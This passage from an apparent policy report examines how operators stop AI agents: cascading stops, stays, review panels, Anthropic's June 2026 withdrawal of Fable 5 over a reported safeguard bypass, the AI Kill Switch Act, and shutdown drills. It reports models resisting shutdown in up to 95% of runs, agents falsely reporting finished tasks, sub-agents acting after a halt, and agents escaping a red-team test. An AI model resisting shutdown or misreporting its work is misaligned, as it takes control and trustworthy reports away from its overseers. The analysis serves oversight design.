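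The formula suits a platform with hundreds of operators better than the manufacturer's system, where a cascade can't exceed six. It also adds the two sources of further stops as if neither affected the other. Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, found that defaults and forced asset sales, which both spread distress between financial institutions, can greatly amplify each other. Similarly, if a technical failure makes the builder miss a payment, that may set off triggers that the original stop would not have.

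Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive formulas of the same form for groups of AI agents. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, model a compromise that spreads between agents through shared tools and logins. The outbreak stays small if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average. Above one, it can spread to a fixed share of the group, whatever its size. In their model, that share is about 31% for an average of 1.2 and 58% for 1.5. In another version, each harmful event directly causes $\eta$ others on average, which multiplies the rate of harmful events by $1/(1-\eta)$.

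But they model the spread of harm, while a stay limits the spread of stops. Limiting stops can let harm spread, because cutting connections is one of the main ways to contain a compromise. Suppose each compromised agent infects 0.6 others when operators can cut one another off freely, and 0.9 when a stay prevents this. The stay then raises the average outbreak from 2.5 agents to 10, even though it reduces the cascade of stops from 5 to 1.4. This is the main reason to require that the suspect system lose its power to act.

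That power includes sending messages to other agents. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a compromised agent can persuade another agent to do something harmful using its own legitimate permissions. In their example, each affected agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links alone and 0.4 through persuasion alone, so neither route would sustain an outbreak by itself. Together they give 1.2, which is enough to sustain one, provided that an agent persuaded to act can then spread harm by either route. Blocking the purchasing agent's payments key is therefore not enough if the agent can still email other companies' agents.

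Operators will find it hard to measure $m$. If ten of them stop within an hour, they may have been reacting to one another, or they may all use the same faulty model. Nagaraj and Lee warn that overall counts can't separate contagion from a common cause. This matters because a stay helps operators that were only copying one another but endangers those that share a fault. Each operator should therefore record why it stopped.

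A value of $m$ from a quiet month may also be too low for a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that rely more on one another under stress can endanger the whole group even if every agent uses a different model. That AI agents do this is still a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, off-the-shelf language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals, but nobody has tested whether this changes under stress. The employees who decide whether to cut off a partner may well be more easily alarmed than the models.

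### How long a stay can last

The stay has to be long enough for a review and short enough that waiting doesn't cost more than it saves. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $C$ the cost of the cascade that the stay holds back, and $h$ the harm that each extra minute adds if the alarm is real. Suppose the stay lasts $t$ minutes and ends in a correct decision. If the alarm was false, the stay has saved $C$. If it was real, the other stops go ahead anyway, so the stay has saved nothing and has added harm of $ht$. The stay is worthwhile when $(1-p)C > pht$, or

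$$t < \frac{(1-p)C}{ph}.$$

If each needless stop costs $140,000, reducing the cascade from five stops to 1.4 saves about $500,000. The table uses this saving as $C$. All amounts and probabilities are illustrative.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Longest worthwhile stay at $20,000 of harm a minute | Longest worthwhile stay at $1 million of harm a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
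| 50% | 25 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 90% | 2.8 minutes | 3.3 seconds |

If the review takes an hour and the harm is $20,000 a minute, the stay is worthwhile only when the probability of a real fault is below about 29%. At $1 million a minute, people would rarely have time for a review, so the operators might as well let the secondary stops go ahead.

The added harm depends mainly on how well the first halt worked. If the agent has lost all its logins and no copy is running, $h$ is close to zero and the formula allows a stay of almost any length. The cost of waiting then becomes the limit. Suppose the stay costs the other operators $w$ a minute whether or not the alarm is real, perhaps because staff have to do the agent's work. The limit becomes

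$$t < \frac{(1-p)C}{ph+w}.$$

With $p$ at 10%, $h$ at zero and $w$ at $200, this comes to 2,250 minutes, or about 37 hours. That is close to the two days a bank stay can last, and the reason is similar. The party under suspicion is doing no new harm.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly clear 5% of real faults, and each such mistake costs $10 million. When $p$ is 10%, the average cost of these mistakes is $50,000. At $20,000 a minute, this shortens the limit from 225 minutes to 200. When $p$ is 50%, the average cost is $250,000, which cancels all of the expected saving, so no stay is worthwhile.

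Nobody will know these numbers during an incident, so the operators should agree on a few standard lengths of stay beforehand. They might allow two hours if the agent has lost its logins and only one customer is affected, and 20 minutes if other customers' agents are still running the same software. There should be no stay if any of those agents could do irreversible harm.

A stay can end before the stopped service returns. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned only after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the known way around its safeguards, and no payments firm would wait that long. But a builder that has already tested another model might switch to it in a couple of hours, after which its partners have less reason to leave.

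### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

The formula treats harm as money lost at a steady rate, which is a poor description of a disaster. Suppose that, if the alarm is real, a remaining agent has a one in 10,000 chance each minute of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $100,000 a minute, so with $p$ at 10% the formula allows a stay of 45 minutes. Over two hours, the chance of the disaster would be about 1.2%, which the formula counts as a certain loss of roughly $12 million. A large firm can survive losing $12 million, but a $1 billion loss might destroy it. The formula is even less suited to losses that money can't repair, such as deaths.

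For harm of this kind, the operators need to remove the dangerous ability before the stay begins. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for an extreme case, in which an irreversible act takes no time and monitoring and intervention don't affect how likely it is. Under those assumptions, only removing the agent's ability to act makes the act less likely.

The result follows directly from the assumptions, but it shows why promising to watch the other agents closely during a stay is a poor substitute for taking away their power to act. A halt that takes away the agent's login in time does make the act less likely. Nagaraj and Lee add that their result no longer holds if the act takes time to become final. If large payments by every remaining agent take an hour to become final, a 20-minute stay is much less dangerous.

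### Objections to the stay

The most serious objection is that a stay could delay a stop that turns out to be necessary. Exempting operators that see harm themselves helps only if they are monitoring the system. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent that will breach a risk limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks it ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem and react, but one that checks every 30 seconds will be too late. An operator that reads its logs once a day should therefore not agree to a stay on a fast-moving system. Even an attentive operator may be unable to see the harm, in which case the stay may delay a stop that would have prevented it. Strict conditions and a short time limit make this less likely but can't rule it out.

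*The unintended impact of swap stays on financial stability*, an economist's argument in Risk.net, suggests that stays in banking could do more harm than good when leverage in swaps is shrinking. Before Lehman failed, policymakers had long exempted derivatives from stays to make one firm's failure less likely to spread to its counterparties. An AI stay carries a similar risk because it keeps the payments firm tied to a builder that may be in serious trouble. That risk isn't worth taking if a system has few secondary triggers. Reducing $m$ from 0.3 to 0.2 shortens the average cascade only from 1.4 stops to 1.25, and the operators could probably do better by deleting a trigger or two from their contracts.

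An operator might also abuse the stay. A builder that expects to lose its customers could halt one harmless sub-agent and claim protection for the whole business to keep them from leaving. The stay should therefore cover only triggers that the halt itself set off, and an operator should get only one stay for each incident. Each operator could also be limited to, say, two stays a year unless the other operators agree to more. The builder could still gain a few hours this way, but during that time its agent would be off and the other firms would be reading its logs.

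Finally, firms may leave before the stay begins. If the payments firm hears a rumour that the builder is about to pause its agent, it can close the account while it still has the right to. Dealers left Lehman early in much the same way. A stay could therefore bring forward some of the stops it was supposed to prevent.

The operators could respond by making the stay reach back 24 hours. A firm that had cut off a partner in that time would have to restore the service until the stay ended, unless it had evidence of harm or some other unrelated reason. This is more practical for AI services than for swaps, since the payments firm can usually reopen an account within minutes. It wouldn't help a customer that had already missed a delivery, and a determined firm could leave 25 hours early. But rumours that far ahead are less reliable, and a payments firm that acted on every one would lose a lot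 of customers.

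## Deciding who may order, contest and lift a stop

A stay restrains the operators that would stop second, but somebody has to order the first stop, hear objections to it and end it. These powers can go to different people. The manufacturer might let any of its buyers pause the purchasing agent by phone but require two managers to restart it. The operators could keep the powers, give them to a joint body or an independent reviewer, or leave them to a government.

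### When operators don't use their stops

An operator can usually act fastest, because it controls a stop point and sees part of what the agent is doing. When operators fail, it is usually by doing nothing. In 340 of the incidents that Perez studied, a stop was available and nobody used it. Operators may hold back because a stop would lose them fees, but that is not the only reason.

The riders who passed the trapped man near Boston had no fees to lose and needed nobody's permission to press the emergency button. Two briefly pulled at him and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. After he died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator, with the same button, trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. News coverage of the death may have helped as much as the campaign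 did.

Training and a clear rule don't solve the problem either. Pilots are supposed to climb away and try again if their approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings presumably turn out fine, which may teach pilots that the rule is too cautious. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

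The builder of the purchasing agent could also make inaction safe by having its software hold the shrink-film order until a buyer approves or rejects it. A buyer would then in effect stop the order by doing nothing.

People who notice a problem often lack the authority to stop the system. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. The builder could similarly let any support engineer pause one customer's agent, but let only the manager on duty pause all customers' agents.

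### Joint bodies and independent reviewers

A joint body, such as a committee with a member from each operator, can combine what its members know. The payments firm would learn that the manufacturer is opening a second plant, so it wouldn't mistake forty orders for fraud.

A committee's main weakness is speed. Suppose it has five members, and each has a 60% chance of answering the phone within half an hour at night. The chance of reaching at least three, enough for a majority, is about 68%, while the chance of reaching at least one is $1-0.4^5$, or about 99%. It therefore makes sense to let any one member order a pause but require a majority to lift it.

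A committee may also fail because its members won't carry out its decisions. The voluntary group that fought the Conficker worm couldn't force anyone to act, so the operators need a contract that obliges them to comply. Members may also be rivals. If two agent builders share a platform, each gains customers while the other's agent is off, so neither should vote on the other's restart.

An independent reviewer has no fees to lose and no rival to hurt, but often lacks the access or power to do much. Perez gives several examples. The EU's scientific panel can alert the authorities to a risk from a general-purpose model, but it can't compel the developer to give it access or require anyone to act on its findings. Connecticut plans a voluntary pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five approved organisations may check AI models, but the state can't use the results in its own civil or administrative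 enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with the access of an employee and a right to publish. These evaluators would know much more, but their access would depend on contracts with the companies they were evaluating.

An outside reviewer is also unlikely to know how much shrink film a plant needs. The reviewer is better suited to settling disputes once the agent is paused, when there is time to ask. All the operators should share the reviewer's fee so that the builder doesn't pay it alone.

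### Government orders

A government can bind firms that have signed no agreement, and can order a stop even when every operator wants to continue. But it may act late. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th and European regulators did so on the 12th. The US regulator grounded it on the 13th, the last of the main aviation authorities to do so.

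A regulator with the power to order a stop may stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

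The strengths of the four can be combined by splitting up the decisions. For the purchasing agent, the division might be:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Pause this agent | Any operator, or any buyer at the manufacturer |
| Pause the agents of all the builder's customers | The builder's manager on duty, or any two other operators |
| Rule on an objection | A panel that includes an independent reviewer |
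| Lift a disputed pause | The panel, by majority |
| Compel an operator that refuses to stop | A court or regulator |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a public authority stopping a widely used AI model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

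Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required the company to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company said the letter contained no details of the national security concern behind it. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

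The order required only a partial stop, since American citizens could have kept their access. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't establish a customer's nationality, and foreign employees may use an American firm's account. So Anthropic turned both versions off for everyone and left its other models running.

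Willison (2026), a customer, recorded when Fable 5 stopped responding by running a program that sent it a short greeting about once a minute. The last normal reply came just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and the next request failed. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, but nothing switched the program to it automatically. A purchasing agent whose software specified Fable 5 would have stopped working that Friday night unless its builder had set up an automatic switch.

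Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. After the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic chose and ran those tests, and the government never published a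 specific finding, so outsiders can't properly compare their cases.

Anthropic also objected to the standard of proof. It said that if every developer's models were recalled over a narrow bypass, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially halt. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day, with the cloud resellers to follow as soon as possible. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests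 than before, so customers didn't get back quite the same product. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

### Partial stops and conditions for restarting

A partial stop works only if the operator can already separate the people or actions it covers from the rest. Operators should therefore list in advance the distinctions their systems can make, such as by account, product or type of request, and an authority should ask for this list before it writes an order. The concern in June was a way of using the model rather than who used it, so an order to restrict certain cybersecurity requests might have matched that concern more closely. It would have blocked some legitimate work, since nobody had yet built a classifier for the technique, but it could have left the model available for everything else.

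The June order also left unclear what would end it. Aviation orders are clearer about this. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery failures, it allowed flights to resume once an airline had modified the battery system by an approved method. If the Commerce Department had named a similar condition on the first day, such as blocking the demonstrated technique in 99% of tests, Anthropic would have known what to build. An authority often doesn't know the right repair that early, but it could set a date, perhaps three days later, by which it must state its conditions. Conditions can also be too narrow, because blocking one technique doesn't show that the next one will fail.

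Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If governments adopted the scale, they and AI companies could at least base their disputes on the same four criteria. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the arrangement a fragile truce, and for now it rests largely on goodwill.

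### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop its AI system. Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system or one that incorporates it, offer the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. In the purchasing example, only the model provider would clearly be covered, though a large cloud host that sold access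 to the model might be too.

Companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that such an incident had occurred. Any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
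- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

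An order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through audits or inspections.

The bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring a fallback, such as moving services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, but doesn't directly require one. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring other graduated measures, such as reducing computing power or disabling a single capability, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

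A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Penalties could be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the maximum emergency rate, a company with $500 million in annual covered revenue would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

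The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that prompted it. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would surely argue that the exclusion still applied. A clearer text would exclude only events that stay inside the test.

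The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either, because tricking a model into finding software flaws doesn't fit any of the four triggers unless very serious harm follows. Lieu nevertheless cited Fable and Mythos among his reasons for the bill, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

### Critics, supporters and rival bills

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when they are justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official and lists the measures, but its triggers are much vaguer. The concealment trigger has no minimum level of harm, so on a literal reading it would cover a model that hid a failed software test from a monitoring program. The bill also refers to "another high-stakes context" without defining it.

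Vague triggers make misuse easier. An administration could use a trivial incident against a company it disliked. The same department would decide whether the incident had occurred, choose the measures and hear the first appeal. Perez notes that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming. Companies' submissions would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress.

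Supporters worry about the risk of having no such power. Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to be able to shut down their own systems, even as those systems begin to carry out financial transactions and control transport. Moran presents the bill as a way for people to keep control of a technology that should continue to advance. To answer concerns about misuse, supporters can point to the proportionality requirement, court review, and the fact that the company itself would carry out any order. Officials would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) explains.

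The June withdrawal supports both sides. The government stopped a model used by hundreds of millions of people without any law written for the purpose, so rejecting the bill wouldn't prevent abrupt orders. A known procedure with a route to court would be better for the company than an unexplained letter. But the bill doesn't limit the government's power over exports, and officials who found its conditions inconvenient could send another letter. Every order could expire after a short period unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence, as Perez proposes for emergency orders generally. Each order could also state what the company must do to restart. These two changes would answer much of the criticism without weakening the power in an emergency.

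On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Its main rival in the House, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), came out on the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would make developers of the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to checks by independent organisations. The original version would also have barred states from imposing new duties in some of these areas. In November, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed keeping more protective state laws, but according to Broadband Breakfast the revised text had not appeared by 26 November. The two bills could work together, since the independent checks might supply evidence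 needed for an emergency order.

### Stop duties in the EU and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop an AI system among several parties. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents certain risks, and must inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that doesn't meet the Act's requirements. National authorities can't press the stop button themselves, but they can order a withdrawal or recall if an operator doesn't fix the problem. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use.

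The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one inside the purchasing agent, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law can also put the duty on the wrong firm. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The firm that trained the model and still runs it must give the new provider information and technical access, but mainly for meeting the Act's requirements rather than for stopping the system.

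Under the timetable adopted in 2024, most of these rules apply from 2 August 2026, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products were to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products. A firm should check whether a postponement covers its system before assuming that Articles 14 and 26 already bind it or its partners. Buying cartons isn't a high-risk use listed in the Act, so neither article would normally apply to the purchasing agent. They could apply if the builder sold a version that screened job applicants.

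Few other laws go even this far. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop. Apart from the EU's Act, they are:

- Two Korean laws. One lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the other lets a minister order an operator to end a violation.
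- Vietnam's AI law, which gives both companies and authorities a role in suspending a system after a serious incident.
- Two sets of Chinese measures, which let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control information.
- California's AI Transparency Act. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

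Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the first Korean law apply to a system in operation. The others suspend a service, end a use or punish a violation. Seven in forty slightly understates the law's coverage, because thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those thirteen as one gives seven in 28, still only a quarter.

Company policies don't fill the gap. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain commitments to delay development or withhold a release, but none provides for halting a model that is already running. In practice all three companies can halt a running model, as Anthropic did in June, but their customers can't tell from the frameworks when they would.

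### What operators should put in their contracts

Since there is so little law on these questions, operators have to settle most of them in their contracts. A suspension clause should state what each firm may stop, on what evidence, and for how long before a review. It should require the narrowest stop that deals with the danger.

Notice can come after the stop when there is no time to give it beforehand, but it should come quickly. Google Cloud gave Railway no individual warning before suspending its account in May. The contract might require the operator ordering a stop to send the notice that starts a stay within 15 minutes, along with the name of a person who can reverse a mistake at any hour. The same rule should apply to automatic suspensions.

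The contract should also let the model provider obey a government order to suspend a model immediately, without being in breach. In return, the provider could name a replacement model in advance, stop charging for the suspended one, and let the builder leave if the suspension lasts more than, say, 30 days. A builder that buys the model through a cloud reseller should ask when the reseller would restore it, since in July the resellers restored access later than Anthropic's own services did.

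The operators' agreement needs a separate clause on preserving evidence, because a review depends on the logs. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The purchasing agent's operators could agree to the same retention period and decide who may read which records.

Liability for a wrongful stop is the hardest clause to get right. Take the earlier figures, in which a needless two-hour pause costs $200 and a bad order costs $20,000. For the operators as a group, a pause is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds about 1%. Now suppose the payments firm would have to pay the whole $200 if it was wrong, but would bear only $100 of the loss from a bad order. It would pause the agent only if the probability exceeded

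$$\frac{200}{200+100} \approx 67\%.$$

The contract would have to cap the firm's liability at $1 to bring its threshold back to about 1%. A firm should therefore pay almost nothing for an honest mistake. The operators could compensate the manufacturer from a common fund instead.

Complete immunity would go too far, because a firm that faced no liability might stop the agent at the slightest doubt or to help its own competing product. London's railway byelaws punish people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who honestly mistakes steam for smoke should not be punished. The contract could apply the same standard, making an operator pay in full for a stop without reasonable cause. It could also make an operator pay for ignoring clear evidence that a stop was necessary, because otherwise doing nothing would often be the cheapest choice.

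### A review procedure for the purchasing agent

Most pauses won't need a formal review. If the buyer sees at once that the shrink-film order came from a misread decimal point, and nobody objects, the manufacturer and the builder can lift the pause themselves. A panel takes over when an operator objects or nobody can explain what happened.

The panel might have three members: one from the manufacturer, one from an operator that neither built nor halted the agent, such as the cloud host, and the independent reviewer. Two votes decide. For the pause that began at eleven on Tuesday, the timetable could be:

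| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11:15 a.m. | Every operator that controls a login confirms that the agent can't act |
| Tuesday, noon | The operators hand over their evidence |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | The panel makes its first decision |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | The panel makes its final decision, a day before the quote for the pump seals expires |

The builder supplies the agent's logs, the held order and a list of recent changes to the model or software. The manufacturer supplies its stock levels and usual quantities, and the payments firm supplies any reports of fraud by the new supplier. If one of them withholds a record it should have, the panel may assume the record would have counted against that company.

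The panel hears from whoever raised the alarm, the builder, the firm that made the stop and the buyer who knows what the plant needs. Anyone who would suffer from a longer pause, such as a supplier waiting for an answer, can send a short written statement. The employee who raised the alarm should be able to speak without a manager present. The agent can't be a witness, but reviewers may examine its explanation of the order and should check it against records that the agent couldn't alter.

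The panel can then choose one of four decisions:

1. **Resume.** The agent returns to its usual limits.
2. **Resume with limits.** The panel sets each limit and the date or test that ends it, such as a $1,000 ceiling until the builder has fixed the decimal error.
3. **Extend the pause once.** The panel names the missing evidence, who must supply it and by when.
4. **Shut down.** The panel states what would have to change before anyone could set the agent up again.

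The panel gives its reasons in writing, briefly on the day and in full within a week. An operator with new evidence may ask the panel to reconsider, but the decision stands in the meantime. The panel can't make the mail service reconnect an agent that the service still believes is dangerous, but it can find that the refusal has no reasonable cause, after which the mail service is liable for the cost.

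If the panel reaches no decision by one o'clock on Tuesday, the agent stays paused, and the stay on the other operators' secondary triggers expires. If the panel still hasn't decided by five on Wednesday, the pause continues and the manufacturer's staff order the seals. Shutting the agent down just because time ran out would cost about $10,000 and add little safety while the pause was holding. After 30 days the agent's saved quotes and prices would be worthless anyway, so its access could lapse then.

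This default suits an agent whose work people can do by hand. For a system that sorts emergency patients, where a long pause could itself kill people, the default might be to resume with a doctor approving each decision. The builder holds most of the evidence about its agent, so it shouldn't be able to restart the agent by stalling. But when a government has ordered the stop, officials control the timetable, so the order should lapse if they don't renew it by the deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could instead keep an order in force by not answering the company's petition.

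## Testing whether the stop works

In theory, the builder can stop the purchasing agent in one minute and the manufacturer can revoke its logins in ten. The operators can test this by stopping the agent together when nothing is wrong.

### A joint drill

The drill needs a copy of the agent with its own logins, a test mailbox, a payments account holding a few dollars, and people playing the suppliers. The stop itself should be real. If the payments firm only reports that it could revoke the key, the drill could miss a problem such as the only employee who knows how being on holiday. Occasionally pausing the live agent is also worthwhile, since the copy may differ from it and a needless two-hour pause costs only about $200.

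Beforehand, the operators give the copy work that is awkward to interrupt, such as a half-placed order, a payment scheduled for later and several sub-agents collecting quotes. The drill then has five stages:

1. **Trigger.** Someone feeds the agent a faulty stock figure so that it prepares an order for ten times the usual shrink film. The operators can announce the first drill in advance. Later ones should surprise the staff on duty, sometimes at night, with one person at each firm in on the secret and an agreed phrase that means "this is a real emergency".
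2. **Halt.** Each operator uses its own stop point and tells the others. The payments firm checks that its system postpones closing the manufacturer's account, as the temporary stay requires.
3. **Watch.** All the operators search their own records for activity that continues.
4. **Fallback.** Staff or a weaker model order the pump seals.
5. **Restart.** The operators bring the agent back in the agreed order and check that no held payment goes out by itself.

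During a shutdown drill, operators have to keep watching for longer than the longest timer in the system. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents whose software woke them every 30 minutes by default to look for work. Operators who stopped watching such an agent after 20 minutes could easily miss its next action. Operators should also keep the drill's schedule out of any mailbox the agent reads.

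### What to measure

Four measurements show how well the stop worked:

- **Time to halt** runs from the order until the last action by any agent. The operators should record separately how long people took to give the order.
- **Share of agents reached** is the number of agents that the order stopped, divided by the number running when it went out.
- **Actions after the order** covers everything the agents did to the outside world after that moment, with irreversible actions listed separately.
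- **Time to restore** runs from the order until normal work has resumed and the records are correct.

Suppose the builder orders a halt, and forty seconds later its screen shows that the main agent and all 18 sub-agents have stopped. But some of those sub-agents had started six more, which never appeared on the builder's list. These six keep emailing suppliers until their 15-minute lifetimes run out.

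| Measure | Builder's records alone | All operators' records |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | 40 seconds | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| Share of agents reached | 19 of 19 (100%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Actions after the order | None | 19 emails, two of which accepted quotes |
| Time to restore | 35 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |

The problem is visible in the mail service's log, which contains 25 senders, while the builder's list has only 19 agents. Comparing the two works only if every sub-agent has its own identity. With a shared login, the log would still contain the late emails but wouldn't identify which agents sent them. The restart took longer than the builder expected because the main agent reordered goods that two of the stray sub-agents had already bought, and staff had to cancel the duplicates.

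An average would have hidden all this. The median agent stopped within 40 seconds, which would look excellent in a summary.

An agent's statement that it has stopped is poor evidence too. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it because it could not halt its own processing. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents report that tasks were finished when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The operators should instead try the revoked login themselves and confirm that it fails.

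A drill also gives the operators a more reliable estimate of $m$, the average number of further stops that each stop causes, because they know what started the cascade. The estimate may still be lower than the value of $m$ in a crisis.

### Whether agents accept a halt

Schlatter and colleagues, who found resistance in up to 97% of runs, asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for OpenAI's o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

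Thorstad thinks people have read too much into these results. The task was harmless, it was the only one in the study, and the cases of resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. These are good reasons not to infer that future AI systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which is the inference that mainly concerns Thorstad. They are less reassuring to operators, because someone stopping an agent in an emergency may not word the order carefully.

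Resistance is much rarer when the interruption is ordinary. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop order, using six wordings, at various points in recordings of agents doing programming work. They gave each model a way to check the order's digital signature. In 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to obey 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the orders on the three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set, while the highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Most of these figures are far below the 16% in the benchmark of benign scenarios that Perez cites, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

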